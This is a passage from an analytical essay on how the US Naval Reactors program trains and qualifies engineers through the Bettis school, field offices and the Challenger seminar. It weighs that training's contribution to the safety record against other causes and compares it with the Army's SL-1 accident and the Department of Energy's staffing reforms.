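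According to his obituary in the University of Pittsburgh's University Times, Larry Foulke earned a doctorate in nuclear engineering at MIT in 1967, served in the Army's reactor program until 1968, and taught at the Bettis school from 1969 to 1972, early in a long career at Bettis and Westinghouse. By then, headquarters had stopped hiring experienced people from outside, but its contractor could still hire them. Students who would spend their careers among people with the same training therefore had at least one teacher who had learned the subject elsewhere.

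Naval Reactors decides what graduates of the school must know, since the course has to meet the office's educational requirements. Maxfield's Naval Reactors representative says the contractor "facilitates" the course. Most likely, the government sets the aims and the safety rules, and the laboratory arranges the teaching. It is not public who chooses the lecturers, writes the examinations or approves changes to the syllabus. But the director of Naval Reactors has direct legal authority over both laboratories, so headquarters could presumably change any part of the course.

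The contractor thus teaches the people who will direct it, which has practical advantages. According to Krahn, technical direction requires government engineers as capable as the contractors' best. The laboratories were among the few places that could teach naval reactor design at that level, because much of the material is classified and the people who understood it worked there. A lecturer who has just spent a month on a heat-transfer problem can also tell students which simplifications failed. Students also get to know engineers they will later have to question, often by telephone and without going through their managers.

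The risk is that students learn the laboratory's mistakes along with its methods. Suppose the lecturers leave a small term out of a heat-flow equation because it has never mattered in the laboratory's work. Years later, a new design makes the term important. The laboratory's engineers leave it out from habit, and the headquarters engineer who checks the calculation may not notice, because he learned the same method from them. A young engineer may also be reluctant to reject a former teacher's work.

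Another problem before 2009 was that one company taught government engineers who would also have to judge another company's designs. An engineer taught by Westinghouse staff might later have to choose between a Bettis proposal and one from Knolls. There is no direct evidence that this favored Bettis, but a Knolls manager could reasonably have worried about it.

Several arrangements reduced these risks. Students had first learned the subject in the government's own introductory course rather than from the contractor. The laboratories worked for a fixed fee, with no bonuses, and did no unrelated business, so a lecturer's employer had little to gain directly from winning students over to a particular design.

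The two laboratories also checked each other. NASA found that Naval Reactors sent the requirements for a new reactor to both and chose one to lead the design. The other led work on some components and independently reviewed the rest. Engineers at Knolls therefore had a chance to catch any mistake that Bettis had taught its students. Since 2009 the designers and reviewers have had the same employer, which has probably weakened this check.

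### Three hundred engineers and 5,500 laboratory staff

In 2003 the two laboratories had about 5,500 employees, most of them scientists and engineers. Headquarters had 300 engineers, so the laboratories had about 18 employees, including at least nine scientists and engineers, for each of them. At 60 places a year, the school would have needed about 46 years to train half of the laboratory staff, even if headquarters had sent no one. The school could therefore spread the program's common technical doctrine mainly through the headquarters engineers who approved the work.

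NASA's description of the approval process suggests that if Knolls engineers wanted to change the design of a pump, they would have written a formal recommendation without first asking headquarters what it would accept, so that the laboratory remained responsible for its own judgment. If anyone at Knolls disagreed, the recommendation had to include the objection and the reasons for not following it. The author was also expected to send copies to interested people at the other contractor.

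In Washington, the engineer responsible for the pump asked colleagues for comments, often asked the laboratory further questions, and wrote a reply. Engineers in every specialty the reply affected had to agree to it before it went out. Each considered whether the change was sound in his or her own field and whether it was a good idea overall. The director received a copy and could stop the reply. If the reviewers and their section heads could not settle a disagreement, those who objected wrote a dissent and the director heard both sides.

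Without a common education, each reviewer could do little more than approve the part in his or her own field.

The laboratories learn from headquarters' replies. A designer who leaves the stuck control rod out of a shutdown calculation will have to redo it, and will probably include the rod next time. After enough such corrections, a laboratory can follow much of the doctrine even though few of its people have been to the school. However, a correction may teach a rule without the reason for it, which makes it harder for an engineer to recognize a case that the rule does not fit. Naval Reactors encourages engineers to record the reasons for technical decisions in "Why?" documents, partly to keep this knowledge from being lost. It also expects the laboratories to object when they think a reply is technically wrong.

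### Field representatives

Headquarters had another 240 people in field offices in 2003, including about 70 at each laboratory, or one for every 39 laboratory employees. The contractors' engineers were therefore much more likely to meet a field office engineer in person than one from Washington.

An experienced headquarters engineer runs each office. Krahn explains that candidates needed an outstanding record in their own specialty and an interest in the rest of the program. They first spent time with all the important divisions at headquarters, then one or two years as an assistant in a field office. There they had to qualify for that particular site through private study, courses and supervised work, with regular written and oral examinations. They could get their own office only if the representative they had worked for endorsed them. The assistant position still exists, and Maxfield's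 informant at Puget Sound held it in 2024.

This training is longer than the Bettis course and has a different purpose. A valve specialist who becomes a field representative has to deal with welding, radiation control, staffing and a contractor's senior managers. The Bettis school teaches enough physics and engineering to follow most technical arguments, but it cannot teach how a particular shipyard works or which of its problems keep coming back.

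Other field office staff may have different backgrounds. NASA found that most of the staff at shipyards and training reactors were naval officers who had earlier operated reactors as enlisted sailors. They knew from experience how a plant behaves and how tired people make mistakes, experience that design engineers often lack. Bettis graduates were probably a minority at these offices.

Field offices watched the laboratories closely. In the early 1990s the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, counted 919 formal field office audits of the laboratories over three years, or about six a week. Virtually all the problems found were minor. When field staff reported a deficiency, the responsible manager had one week to reply with a plan to correct it. Representatives served for a limited time and then usually returned to headquarters, often to a senior post. This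 rotation presumably kept them from growing too attached to the contractor they oversaw.

### Contractor jobs with required qualifications

Naval Reactors set requirements that contractors had to follow when selecting, training and qualifying employees for some jobs that involved making decisions beside a reactor during a test. Approval by letter works less well for such decisions than for designs, which nobody builds until the reply arrives.

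Krahn gives three examples. Test engineers worked at private and naval shipyards. Startup physicists from Bettis and Knolls took part in refuelings and in the first startup of a new core. Members of joint test groups, also from both laboratories, monitored the testing of whole reactor plants. Headquarters wrote the basic requirements into technical directives, and field representatives checked that the contractors carried them out. Naval Reactors also had some informal influence over other appointments, since contractors usually discussed major personnel changes with it first.

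The rules for physicists and test groups are the clearest example of the government setting one standard for employees of both laboratories while different companies ran them. A startup physicist from Knolls had to meet the same kind of requirement as one from Bettis, and neither company could lower it to fill a vacancy. These rules covered only particular jobs, and most of the laboratories' designers needed no such qualification.

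Naval Reactors handled inspectors differently. Nondestructive testing means checking a part for flaws without cutting it up, for example by X-raying a weld or sending ultrasound through a pipe. Mistakes could be expensive as well as dangerous. In the foreword to Duncan's book, a submarine officer recalls that Rickover would rip out and replace finished installations if he merely suspected something was wrong.

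According to *The qualification of NDT inspection personnel in the naval nuclear propulsion program*, a conference paper from Bettis, industry's inspections were not good enough for naval reactors. Naval Reactors therefore set up its own qualification program under its representative in Pittsburgh, and Bettis took the lead in developing and running it. Every facility that did the relevant inspections, military or civilian, had to send people to Bettis for examinations. Those who passed became certified examiners, who then qualified the inspectors at their own facilities and monitored their work.

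This let a small group at one laboratory set the standard for a whole industry. As a hypothetical example, if Bettis certified 50 examiners and each qualified 20 inspectors, a thousand inspectors would be working to the same standard, although only 50 people had made the trip. The method therefore suits a job with many workers and a fairly narrow skill. Its weakness is that the examiners assess their own employer's workers, and that employer may want more inspectors quickly.

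Westinghouse ran Bettis at the time, so its employees were examining people from other companies, including possible competitors. Knolls very likely did such inspections, in which case the requirement would have applied to it, but the paper's abstract does not name it. The companies apparently accepted the arrangement because Naval Reactors required it.

Some laboratory employees train with the Navy to learn how to operate reactors. In the Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Nuclear Operations Program*, engineering graduates spend six months at Nuclear Power School in South Carolina and nine months at a working plant, either the prototype in New York State or one of two converted submarines in Charleston. According to a copy of a job notice on the site disABLEDperson, the second part lasts ten months and participants qualify as nuclear plant supervisors. They then manage maintenance and testing,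 train sailors, and can later lead teams of about 50 people.

The laboratories' own engineers share more formal training with the fleet than with headquarters. The program now serves a single company, but Bettis was already offering its staff places at Nuclear Power School early this century, when different companies ran the two laboratories. Knolls may well have done the same, since the New York prototype was one of its sites, but this is an inference.

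The laboratory also requires qualifications for other jobs. Engineers heading for its shipyard offices first spend one or two years at Bettis or Knolls, about one year of which goes to qualifying. They must show that they understand the requirements and can work in the field, where they will spend three to five years giving independent advice on the installation, servicing and testing of reactor equipment. The Naval Nuclear Laboratory's *Engineer of Radiological Work*, another job notice, mentions a separate qualification for that post. Both notices date from the period when one company has run both laboratories, so a common standard would not be surprising. It is unclear how much of either qualification Naval Reactors itself prescribes.

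Some of the shared training involved no qualification. By 2003 the program had appointed recognized experts, called process sponsors, in 27 manufacturing and inspection processes, from brazing to software control. The sponsors worked for the laboratories and other contractors, and they advised and mentored people at all of the program's facilities. Different companies ran the two laboratories at the time, but a welding engineer at Knolls could still get help from a specialist employed by another company. The sponsors also passed on knowledge that is hard to put in a specification, such as why a weld that looks sound keeps failing.

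### The Challenger seminar

The course with the widest reach was about the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. The shuttle broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings had failed in one of its booster rockets. The night before, engineers at the company that made the boosters had argued against launching in such cold weather, but their managers overruled them. Naval Reactors wanted its people to study the accident because the same thing could happen between a laboratory and headquarters, or inside either one.

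Knolls began giving the seminar in 1996. It lasted three hours and drew partly on *The Challenger Launch Decision*, a book by the sociologist Diane Vaughan. The instructors first explained how the O-rings had failed and went through the events leading up to the accident. Then the participants discussed what engineers and managers could learn from it. The main lesson for managers was to seek out minority opinions rather than wait for doubters to come forward.

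NASA sent 15 senior managers along with its study team to the seminar's 143rd session, in May 2003. By then more than 5,000 people in the naval program had attended, an average of about 35 a session. The program includes headquarters, both laboratories, shipyards and the fleet, and there is no breakdown of the 5,000 by employer. Bettis engineers probably attended, so the seminar probably drew people from both laboratories while different companies ran them, but the total doesn't prove this.

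Three hours each for 5,000 people comes to 15,000 hours, about the total class time of 27 students at the Bettis school. In that time, the program could give thousands of people a shared example to refer to when someone hesitated to object, but it could not teach them to judge whether the objection was right.

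## How far does common training explain the safety record?

Common training probably helps keep naval reactors safe, but nobody can say how much. The Bettis school's graduates affect a reactor mainly through the proposals they approve, reject or send back, and they work within a system that has many other protections.

### From requirement to signature

Suppose the isolation valves in a submarine's reactor plant have begun to leak because their sealing surfaces have worn down. These valves close off one part of the primary loop from the rest. The laboratory that designed the plant proposes coating the surfaces with a harder, cobalt-rich alloy. The case is invented, but engineers do use such alloys on valves because they resist wear.

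Headquarters sets requirements for a new plant in a specification that both laboratories receive. It may call for a backup for any isolation valve or pump that is critical to safety. NASA found that no single document contained the program's safety standards. They are spread across a large set of technical specifications, which headquarters revises as it learns from operating plants. An engineer who has designed a core under such rules at Bettis is more likely to know the reasons for them. But the program still needs the documents, because people forget and most of the laboratories' engineers never went to the school.

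The laboratory reviews the proposal before sending it, and little of this process depends on the Bettis school. Each laboratory has safety committees, independent of the designers, that can comment on a proposal but cannot approve or block it. If the designers reject a comment, the laboratory's general manager settles the matter. The author must also discuss any remaining objection about reactor safety with the general manager.

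In Washington, the proposal goes to the engineer responsible for valves, who would naturally favor a harder seal. Here a broad training is useful. The engineer has studied nuclear physics and shielding, and may remember what happens to cobalt in a reactor. Even a hard coating wears a little, and the water carries the particles through the core. There the cobalt absorbs neutrons and becomes cobalt-60, which gives off penetrating gamma rays. Some of it settles in pipes and valves that people will later have to repair. Half of any quantity of cobalt-60 decays every 5.3 years:

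fraction left = (1/2)^(years / 5.3)

After ten years about 27% remains. A coating that cures a leak could therefore raise shipyard workers' radiation doses for a decade or more.

If the valve engineer forgets this, someone else may catch it. The engineer drafts a reply and sends it to those who must agree to it and to those who only receive a copy. Anyone in the second group can ask to join the first, or ask for another specialist to join it. A chemist who was only meant to be kept informed can therefore insist on a proper review. The project officer for the ship is also supposed to notice if the engineer has left out a specialty.

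Suppose a chemist wants an alloy without cobalt, and a valve engineer answers that it will wear out sooner. Because they have had the same training, they can break the dispute down into the same quantities: how fast each coating wears, how much of the debris reaches the core, and how much radiation workers would receive while replacing worn seals. They still need laboratory tests to measure these quantities, and someone to decide how much extra maintenance a lower dose is worth. The reactor safety section has no veto, and its view counts the same as any other section's. If the chemist and the valve engineer still disagree, the chemist writes a dissent and the director decides. When a change would significantly affect how sailors run the plant, people with recent experience at sea also review it, and a ship may try the new procedure first.

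An engineer with signature authority then approves the reply. According to Krahn, senior engineers grant that authority only after examining a junior colleague on the principles behind the work and on how each decision will affect the fleet. They value common sense almost as much as technical knowledge. Engineers who earned the Bettis certificate by showing they could do the calculations in a classroom must also convince experienced people to trust their judgment on real equipment.

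According to slides that the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program presented at a 2003 hearing, "almost every design detail and procedure" needed headquarters' technical approval. This requirement turns the training into a standard, because a laboratory has to satisfy the school's graduates before it can change a valve. If the laboratory could ignore their letters, the graduates could offer only well-informed advice.

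### The record

By 2003 the program had accumulated over 5,400 reactor-years without a reactor accident, according to NASA. (One reactor in service for one year adds one reactor-year.) The latest dated official figure is over 7,600, which the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program gives for December 2024. An undated local newspaper article, The Canadian Record's *Texas Panhandle Native Retires as Navy Master Chief After 25 Years*, gives more than 7,700. That is plausible for about the end of 2025, since 97 reactors add roughly 97 reactor-years a year. By April 2026 the ships had covered more than 179 million miles on nuclear power, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026).

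These figures concern reactors, but the Navy has also lost two nuclear-powered submarines. The *Thresher* sank in 1963 with 129 people aboard and the *Scorpion* in 1968 with 99. The program counts neither loss as a reactor accident.

Even a perfect record gives limited information about rare events. If accidents happen at random and at a constant rate, the chance of seeing none is:

chance of no accident = e^(−rate × reactor-years)

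If the true rate were one accident in 2,500 reactor-years, the chance of none in 7,600 would be about 5%, so the true rate is probably lower. But with 97 reactors, that rate would mean an accident about every 26 years, so the record does not rule out a risk that most people would take seriously.

The effect of one course is even harder to detect. If the program would average one accident per 10,000 reactor-years without the Bettis school and one per 20,000 with it, the chance of a clean record so far would be 47% without the school and 68% with it. Halving the accident risk would be a very large benefit, but a clean record would be unsurprising either way.

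### Other explanations

In May 1979, two months after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, Rickover told a House subcommittee that any successful program was "an integrated whole of many factors". He did not believe that any one factor in his own program mattered most. He described an admiral whose conventionally powered ships kept having engineering problems. The admiral asked for a copy of one procedure that Rickover used to find faulty equipment, but it did not solve his problem. Rickover considered training at least as important as any other element, but he meant training officers and sailors to operate the plants. He said less about educating his own engineers, apart from insisting that people who make technical decisions must know the technology.

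His view is sensible but hard to test. If every part depends on all the others, a failed attempt to copy the program can always be blamed on whichever part the imitators left out. Rickover himself, however, told the subcommittee that other methods might also work, and that he would use a better one if he knew of it.

Selection is the most obvious alternative to training as an explanation for the safety record. Krahn calls it probably the most important part of the personnel system, because a poorly chosen person probably cannot be educated or trained to the necessary level. Engineers who were near the top of their college classes might have learned most of what they needed from a shorter course or from colleagues.

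The reactors are also designed to tolerate mistakes. Rickover cooled them with pure ordinary water because industry had long experience with it, and he chose materials with a known history in similar uses. His engineers built full-scale mockups, and a prototype on land went through the sudden changes in power that the ship's plant would later face. Naval plants are designed to give operators time to respond when something goes wrong, and they have alarms only for conditions that require the operator to act. At Three Mile Island, by contrast, over 50 alarms were already active before the accident, and about 100 more went off when it began. In one passage of his testimony, Rickover himself credited this engineering approach with making the program's reactors safe and reliable.

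By 2003 the program had developed 27 plant designs and put them in 210 ships. Almost all the designs used pressurized-water reactors, so when a part failed on one ship, engineers could look for the same fault on many others. Engineers learn less from each failure in an industry with several unrelated kinds of reactor.

One office also controls design and operation. Rickover argued that if separate officials ran research, construction, training and repair, none of them would really be responsible. Under his arrangement, the engineers who approved a valve also learned when it leaked, and they could not pass the problem to another agency.

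The contracts may have helped too. The laboratories earned fixed fees, so they had little reason to hide a problem to meet a deadline. The program had only 30 to 35 critical suppliers in 2003, and many of them did much of their business with the nuclear fleet. These suppliers had time to learn its requirements and a lot to lose by ignoring them. However, the original contractors at both laboratories have since left, and no reactor accident followed, which suggests that a long relationship with one company is not essential. Most of the laboratories' staff presumably stayed when the companies changed, though.

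People stay at headquarters for a long time. In 1979, about a quarter of its engineers had been in the program for more than twenty years. The current director, Admiral William Houston, describes a "career-for-life model" covering civil servants, contractors and military staff. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston* (Houston, 2026), he illustrated the model's value to a Senate subcommittee with the recent refueling of two Los Angeles-class submarines. The program had not refueled a submarine of that class for nearly 15 years, and the new cores had been in storage for decades. A six-month course could not have prepared a new engineer for that work. Houston was asking for money at the time, and he said it was increasingly hard to attract and keep good people.

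A less flattering explanation is fear. The submarine officer who wrote the foreword to Duncan's history says Rickover used personal dominance, power, invective and fear. Rickover's representatives at shipyards and factories, known as "Rickover's spies", sent him weekly reports that nobody else saw. He punished mistakes, usually with unpaid overtime. According to the officer, Rickover also knew that his many enemies in the Navy would use even a small accident to get rid of him.

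Fear of Rickover cannot explain the whole safety record, since he retired in early 1982. The program had passed 1,800 reactor-years by May 1979 and was operating 153 reactors, so it had probably reached about 2,200 reactor-years when he left. Roughly 70% of the reactor-years up to 2024 therefore came under his successors. They kept many of his inspections and reports, which may explain more of the record than fear of him does.

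### Why nobody can separate the causes

To measure what the school adds, a researcher would want to compare two similar programs, one with the school and one without, but the Navy has never had such a pair. Hardly any naval reactors seem to have been running when the school opened, so there is almost no earlier record to compare with. The Soviet navy had several serious reactor accidents, and civilian plants have had them too, but their reactors, builders, crews and management differed from the U.S. Navy's, as well as their training.

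In the 1950s, some of the program's engineers had studied at MIT and others at Bettis. They worked on the same reactors and reviewed one another's proposals, so a safe design can't be credited to one group.

The Navy's SUBSAFE program offers a weak comparison. The Navy set it up after the loss of the *Thresher* to prevent flooding and make sure that a submarine can return to the surface. SUBSAFE relies heavily on certification and audits, and is separate from Naval Reactors and its school. NASA studied the two programs together because it regarded both as highly reliable. So it seems possible to do dangerous engineering well without a Bettis school. But reactors and hulls fail in different ways, so SUBSAFE's success does not mean that Naval Reactors could manage without its school.

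Small mistakes would be a better measure than accidents because there are far more of them. Researchers could count the errors that each reviewer caught in laboratory proposals and the errors that were found only later. If graduates of the school caught more errors than equally able engineers who had not yet attended, that would be evidence that the course helps. Headquarters conducts all its official business in writing, so it has the letters needed for such a study. But much of the material is classified, and no such study is public.

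### What outsiders found

Most public information about the program comes from the program. For example, the *Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* covering 2025 (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) was written on behalf of Naval Reactors, whose director approved the text. Even NASA's report is not fully independent, because it came out of a cooperative exchange and a Naval Reactors official signed off on the accuracy of its description of the program.

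The General Accounting Office (GAO) did a more thorough review. A House subcommittee chairman requested it in August 1989, after allegations of unsafe conditions at Knolls, including overexposure to radiation, unsafe reactor design and improper waste disposal. GAO (1991) covered both laboratories and their prototypes. The investigators wrote to more than 4,000 employees of Knolls and its subcontractors, inviting anyone who knew of a problem to contact them on evenings or weekends. They visited almost every site, took 57 air samples to test for asbestos, and checked radiation records going back to 1967.

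GAO's investigators found no basis for the allegations. No air sample tested positive for asbestos, though the investigators saw some exposed asbestos. They found no evidence that anyone had received more than the federal limit of 5 rem of radiation in a year since 1967, or more than the program's own limit of 2 rem since 1984. GAO's nuclear engineer studied the reactor designs and the incident reports from the prototypes. GAO read over 1,700 of these reports, out of a total that NASA puts at 12,000. GAO chose every report about certain safety systems or possible environmental harm, and every report since the start of 1988. None of those it read described a significant accident, which GAO defined as one that damaged the fuel.

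This is good evidence that the laboratories and prototypes were safe at the time, but it does little to explain why. GAO did not review ships at sea or test what the Bettis school contributed. It also noted that Naval Reactors had historically been exempt from most outside oversight, and that earlier activities had left environmental problems that needed constant monitoring. In 2026 Houston put the program's environmental liabilities at about $7 billion, much of it for old buildings the program has to remove.

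The best-known training failure came to light in Charleston, South Carolina, where the Navy trains reactor operators. In February 2014 the Navy announced that it suspected about 30 senior enlisted instructors of cheating on a written qualification exam. A sailor had reported being offered the answers. By August the Navy had concluded that the cheating had gone on for at least seven years, and it was removing at least 34 sailors.

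The case shows that a certificate may be less reliable than it seems, but it involved operators and does not show that anyone cheated at Bettis. No reactor accident followed, perhaps because instructors also had to pass oral examinations and show their skills on a working plant, or because the plants tolerate a good deal of human error. The case reflects worse on the inspectors. According to NASA, about 20 senior people from headquarters evaluated each training site every two years. If they kept to that schedule, at least three evaluations missed the cheating. An inspector can easily check that an examination took place and that the scores were high enough, but may need a tip from someone inside to learn that the candidates had the answers.

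### Dissent and shared mistakes

Naval Reactors tries to avoid groupthink by encouraging disagreement. Rickover wanted his staff to be able to argue forcefully for views opposed to their own, and to put important arguments in writing, where weaknesses are easier to see. Admiral Frank Bowman, the director in 2003, said he was uncomfortable if he heard no differing opinions on an important decision. Managers were supposed to look for objections when nobody raised any, which was also the main lesson of the *Challenger* seminar.

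The foreword to Duncan's book gives a different picture of Rickover's own time. According to the foreword, Rickover claimed to enjoy professional argument, but anyone slow to recognize his final authority was likely to lose his job. Both accounts could be true, since an engineer might have been free to challenge Rickover about the strength of a weld but much less free to question how he ran the program.

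But even sincere encouragement of dissent works only if somebody notices the mistake. Suppose that four engineers review every proposal and each misses one error in five. If they miss errors independently, all four will miss the same error only 0.16% of the time (0.2⁴). Now suppose that their shared training never taught them to recognize 5% of errors. All four will miss those, so the share of errors that nobody catches rises to about 5.2%, more than thirty times as high. Adding a fifth reviewer from the same school would hardly help, and nobody would write a dissent about these errors because nobody would see them.

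The program gets some outside views, which are a sensible protection against shared mistakes. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which regulates civilian reactors, and its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards review the safety analysis for each new naval plant design. The laboratories receive the Commission's notices about faulty pumps and circuit breakers, and check whether any naval plant uses the same parts. Headquarters staff also study accidents elsewhere, including Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and the Army's SL-1 reactor. But GAO described the program's dealings with the Commission as voluntary, and said that Naval Reactors had acted on "certain comments". An outside reviewer who spots an error that everyone from Bettis has missed may still have to convince them that it is an error.

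## Could other government agencies copy the training?

Other agencies could copy the courses fairly easily, but they found it harder to copy the headquarters that oversaw them, which had enough engineers to judge a contractor's work and the power to reject it. The Army borrowed the Navy's operator training in the 1950s. In the 1990s the Department of Energy came under pressure to choose and qualify its staff as Naval Reactors did. NASA studied the Naval Reactors program shortly before and after it lost the space shuttle *Columbia*.

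### An Army course on the Navy's model

The Army wanted small nuclear plants for remote bases, especially the Arctic radar stations that watched for Soviet bombers. It could resupply these stations only in summer, but a reactor would run for years on one load of fuel. The first plant, later called the SM-1, started up at Fort Belvoir, Virginia, in April 1957.

Major Ernest Graves had to find and train the plant's crew. He had earned a doctorate in physics at MIT in 1951, according to the U.S. Army's *Pioneer in military use of nuclear power provides insight on facility*. He was in charge of nuclear training at Fort Belvoir for two years from 1955, according to the biographical notes in the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Engineer Memoirs*. Graves recalled persuading Rickover to let him see the Navy's course at the *Nautilus* prototype in Idaho. Rickover usually kept visitors away so that they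 would not distract his staff. Graves's first crew spent a summer in class before the plant started, so the visit probably took place in 1955 or 1956.

The Idaho course began with academic work and ended with practice on the reactor, so Graves was copying the Navy's training for operators, not the engineers' course at Bettis. He asked three universities to bid for the academic half and chose the University of Virginia, which was new to the subject but close to Fort Belvoir. The warrant officers and enlisted men studied there for about two months to bring their mathematics and science up to the level of a first- or second-year college student. Two or three officers went to Penn State for three months. The crew then returned to Fort Belvoir and, under an arrangement Rickover had also pioneered, worked for the company building the plant and helped run the plant's 700-hour test.

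Graves also selected candidates carefully. He advertised worldwide, interviewed applicants, and considered both their academic ability and their military records. He took people from all three services, partly because the Navy had many people who knew steam machinery and the Army had none. He also forecast how many officers with a nuclear education the Army would need in its headquarters and elsewhere. His superiors accepted his estimate, which was three or four times the number the Army was then sending to graduate school.

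The Army bought reactors differently from Rickover. James Lampert, who ran the Army program, held posts in both the Army and the Atomic Energy Commission, as Rickover did in the Navy and the Commission. But Lampert's office wanted to show from the start that its plants would be economical, whereas Rickover spent whatever he thought safety and performance required. The Army program awarded the fixed-price SM-1 contract to the lowest bidder. The American Locomotive Company bid $4 million for a plant expected to cost $8 million because it wanted to get into the business.

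The design was almost final by the time Graves arrived. He suggested leaving room to add workshops for research on the fuel, instruments, generators and water chemistry, but nobody took up the idea. The controls turned out so complicated that the plant needed a crew of 18 to 20, while one person could look after a diesel engine by checking the oil twice a day. Good training could not fix that, but the crews could evidently run the plant, which stayed in service until 1973.

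### The SL-1 accident

The SL-1 was another Army prototype, built in Idaho to test a plant for the Arctic stations. Argonne National Laboratory designed it, and Combustion Engineering, a private company, took over operating it in February 1959. Soldiers, sailors and airmen ran it after several months of instruction at Fort Belvoir, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *The SL-1 Reactor* (2024).

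The company shut the reactor down on December 23, 1960, for the holidays and annual maintenance. On January 3, earlier shifts disconnected the control rods from their drive motors to install wires for measuring neutrons in the core. Two qualified operators and a trainee came on duty that afternoon to reconnect the rods, which involved lifting each one a few inches by hand. At 9:01 p.m. the chain reaction surged, and within milliseconds the water around the fuel turned to steam. The steam threw the water above it against the lid of the reactor vessel so hard that the vessel jumped nine feet, and all three men died.

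The central control rod had almost certainly come out much too far and too fast, but nobody knows why. The least implausible explanation in the investigators' report, the Atomic Energy Commission's *SL-1 Accident* (1961), is that the rod stuck and then suddenly came free while someone was pulling hard on it. A rumor persists that one of the men pulled it out on purpose.

Training played some part. The two qualified operators had done the same job at least four times. Their written procedure set a four-inch limit on lifting a rod but gave no reason for it. Someone who knew that a single rod could start the reactor might have stopped pulling when the rod stuck and called for help.

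But a better explanation would not have protected a man who was already pulling on the rod when it broke loose. The investigators estimated that the reactor would start once the central rod had risen about 16 inches. An explosion of that size then required the rod to rise another six to eight inches at about 24 inches a second, which would have taken a third of a second at most. It seems unlikely that the men could have been warned in time, although the investigators thought an audible radiation alarm, or an operator watching the instruments, might have given them enough warning.

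The design was a more serious problem. Pulling out the central rod alone could have started the reactor at any time since it first ran. Naval Reactors' rule that a core must stay shut down with one rod stuck fully out would have excluded such a design. Strips of boron, which absorbs neutrons, had also been bending and flaking off the fuel, so the rods kept the reactor shut down by a smaller margin. A graduate of the Bettis school would probably have objected to the design, having learned the rule by designing a core to meet it. Yet two groups of reactor experts at the Commission reviewed and approved the plans in 1958. They presumably understood the physics as well as any Bettis graduate, but the Commission did not make the rule a requirement until after the accident.

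Supervision was at least as weak. The control rods had been sticking for months, and on December 23 only two of the five dropped cleanly when the operators shut the reactor down. The operators logged such problems, but the company's project manager, who divided his time between Idaho and Connecticut, testified that he did not know about the entries or about any significant trouble with the rods. Commission staff from the Idaho office inspected the plant for safety, but did not cover the nuclear safety of its operation.

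No company supervisor had to be present on routine night shifts. The company had suggested regular supervision because it was doing more development work at the plant, although it did not think safety required supervisors. The Commission's Idaho office and the Army Reactors office, the successor to Lampert's branch, disagreed with the suggestion. One purpose of the project was to find out how a plant ran with only military personnel, and having company supervisors there at night would partly have defeated that purpose.

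The Army Reactors office also had much less power than Naval Reactors. Its deputy head testified that the office could not order changes to the contract or direct operations in its own name. It could observe, advise and recommend. Even if its engineers had recognized the danger, they would have had to persuade another office to act.

The investigators concluded that a prudent operator would not have kept running the reactor in that condition without a thorough analysis. They blamed the company first, then the Commission's offices in Idaho and Washington, and cleared the military crew as a group. This seems fair. More training might have prevented the accident, but a core that stayed shut down with any one rod removed would have prevented it whatever the crew did. Someone with the knowledge and authority to stop the reactor in November or December could also have prevented it.

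Afterwards the Commission changed its rules for reactor design and supervision. According to Idaho National Laboratory's *The Aftermath* (2024), a commissioner told Congress that future reactors could not be started by moving a single rod. The Commission also required fully qualified supervisors for operation and maintenance. At the Idaho site, two-page procedures grew into thick books, and some reactors stayed shut down for two years while committees reviewed them.

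The Army program continued after the accident. Some of its other prototypes performed well, including one on the Greenland ice cap, but leaks and failed welds kept shutting down a mobile plant, the ML-1, which ran for only 664 hours in all. The Army stopped developing new plants in 1965, mainly because they cost far more to build than conventional ones.

### The Department of Energy's staff problem

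The Department of Energy's nuclear weapons sites look like a better match for Naval Reactors, because companies run them for the government, as they do Bettis and Knolls. In the 1990s Krahn, who had left Naval Reactors for the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, argued that the department should learn from his former employer. The board is an independent agency that can recommend safety changes at these sites to the Secretary of Energy but cannot order them.

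Krahn argued that if the department, as a customer, has engineers who know less than the contractor's, they have to rely on the contractor's proposals. They also cannot tell where the contractor is weak or force it to improve. The department practiced management oversight, and Krahn thought technical direction would require different people. He therefore recommended studying Naval Reactors' whole personnel system, from the first interview to signature authority, rather than just its courses.

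Many people at the time believed the two organizations were too different for this to work, especially in how they managed staff. Krahn replied that companies had often borrowed successful methods from firms in other businesses. Both organizations were responsible for nuclear safety, and the department's own directives already set out similar principles for choosing and training people. He also pointed out that Naval Reactors had developed its system over time, making some poor hires in its first years and building on existing Navy programs such as college scholarships. He accepted that some of the details would not fit, since department officials, for instance, rarely have to answer urgent questions from submarines.

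This is a good argument that some of the training could transfer, but it does not address the order in which things would have to happen. By Krahn's own account, Naval Reactors began hiring only beginners after it had enough strong senior engineers to train them. The department would first have to find such engineers, persuade them to work for the government, and keep them while the beginners learned. Krahn saw part of this difficulty and said that jobs at the department's headquarters had to become attractive and prestigious.

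Naval Reactors was more cautious. Its deputy director, Thomas Beckett, told a Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board hearing in 2003 that the lessons might not transfer to organizations with different missions, cultures, leadership or experience. He also stressed some advantages that a course could not provide. The director of Naval Reactors serves for eight years, under a rule that President Reagan introduced when Rickover retired and Congress later made law. A director can therefore see a new engineer through Bettis and into a senior job, while few political appointees at the department stay long enough to do so.

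The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board (1993) had already formally raised the shortage of expertise on June 1, 1993, when it voted unanimously for Recommendation 93-3. The recommendation called on the Department of Energy to improve its technical capability at its defense nuclear sites. Earlier efforts to recruit and train better people had been uncoordinated and too small. The department produced a plan that November. With the board's agreement, the plan also covered an earlier recommendation on training federal and contractor staff.

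Progress was slow. Almost three years after the recommendation, John Crawford (1996) found in *The DOE Technical Personnel Problem*, a report for the Safety Board, that the department still had a serious and persistent shortage of technically qualified people. Crawford had worked at Naval Reactors' headquarters from 1952 to 1963. He and Krahn were both comparing the department with an office they had helped to build, so they may have held the department to a higher standard than other critics would. But the Safety Board itself had consistently called the shortage the most critical problem affecting safety at the sites.

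The department revised its plan in May 1998. One of the plan's main results was the Technical Qualification Program, which requires federal staff who oversee the sites to show that they know their specialty and the facilities they cover. Naval Reactors field representatives qualify in a similar way. The department also had to decide how many experts it needed, and by May 1999, according to the Department of Energy (1999), managers at each site had drawn up staffing plans listing the technical skills and positions they had to keep.

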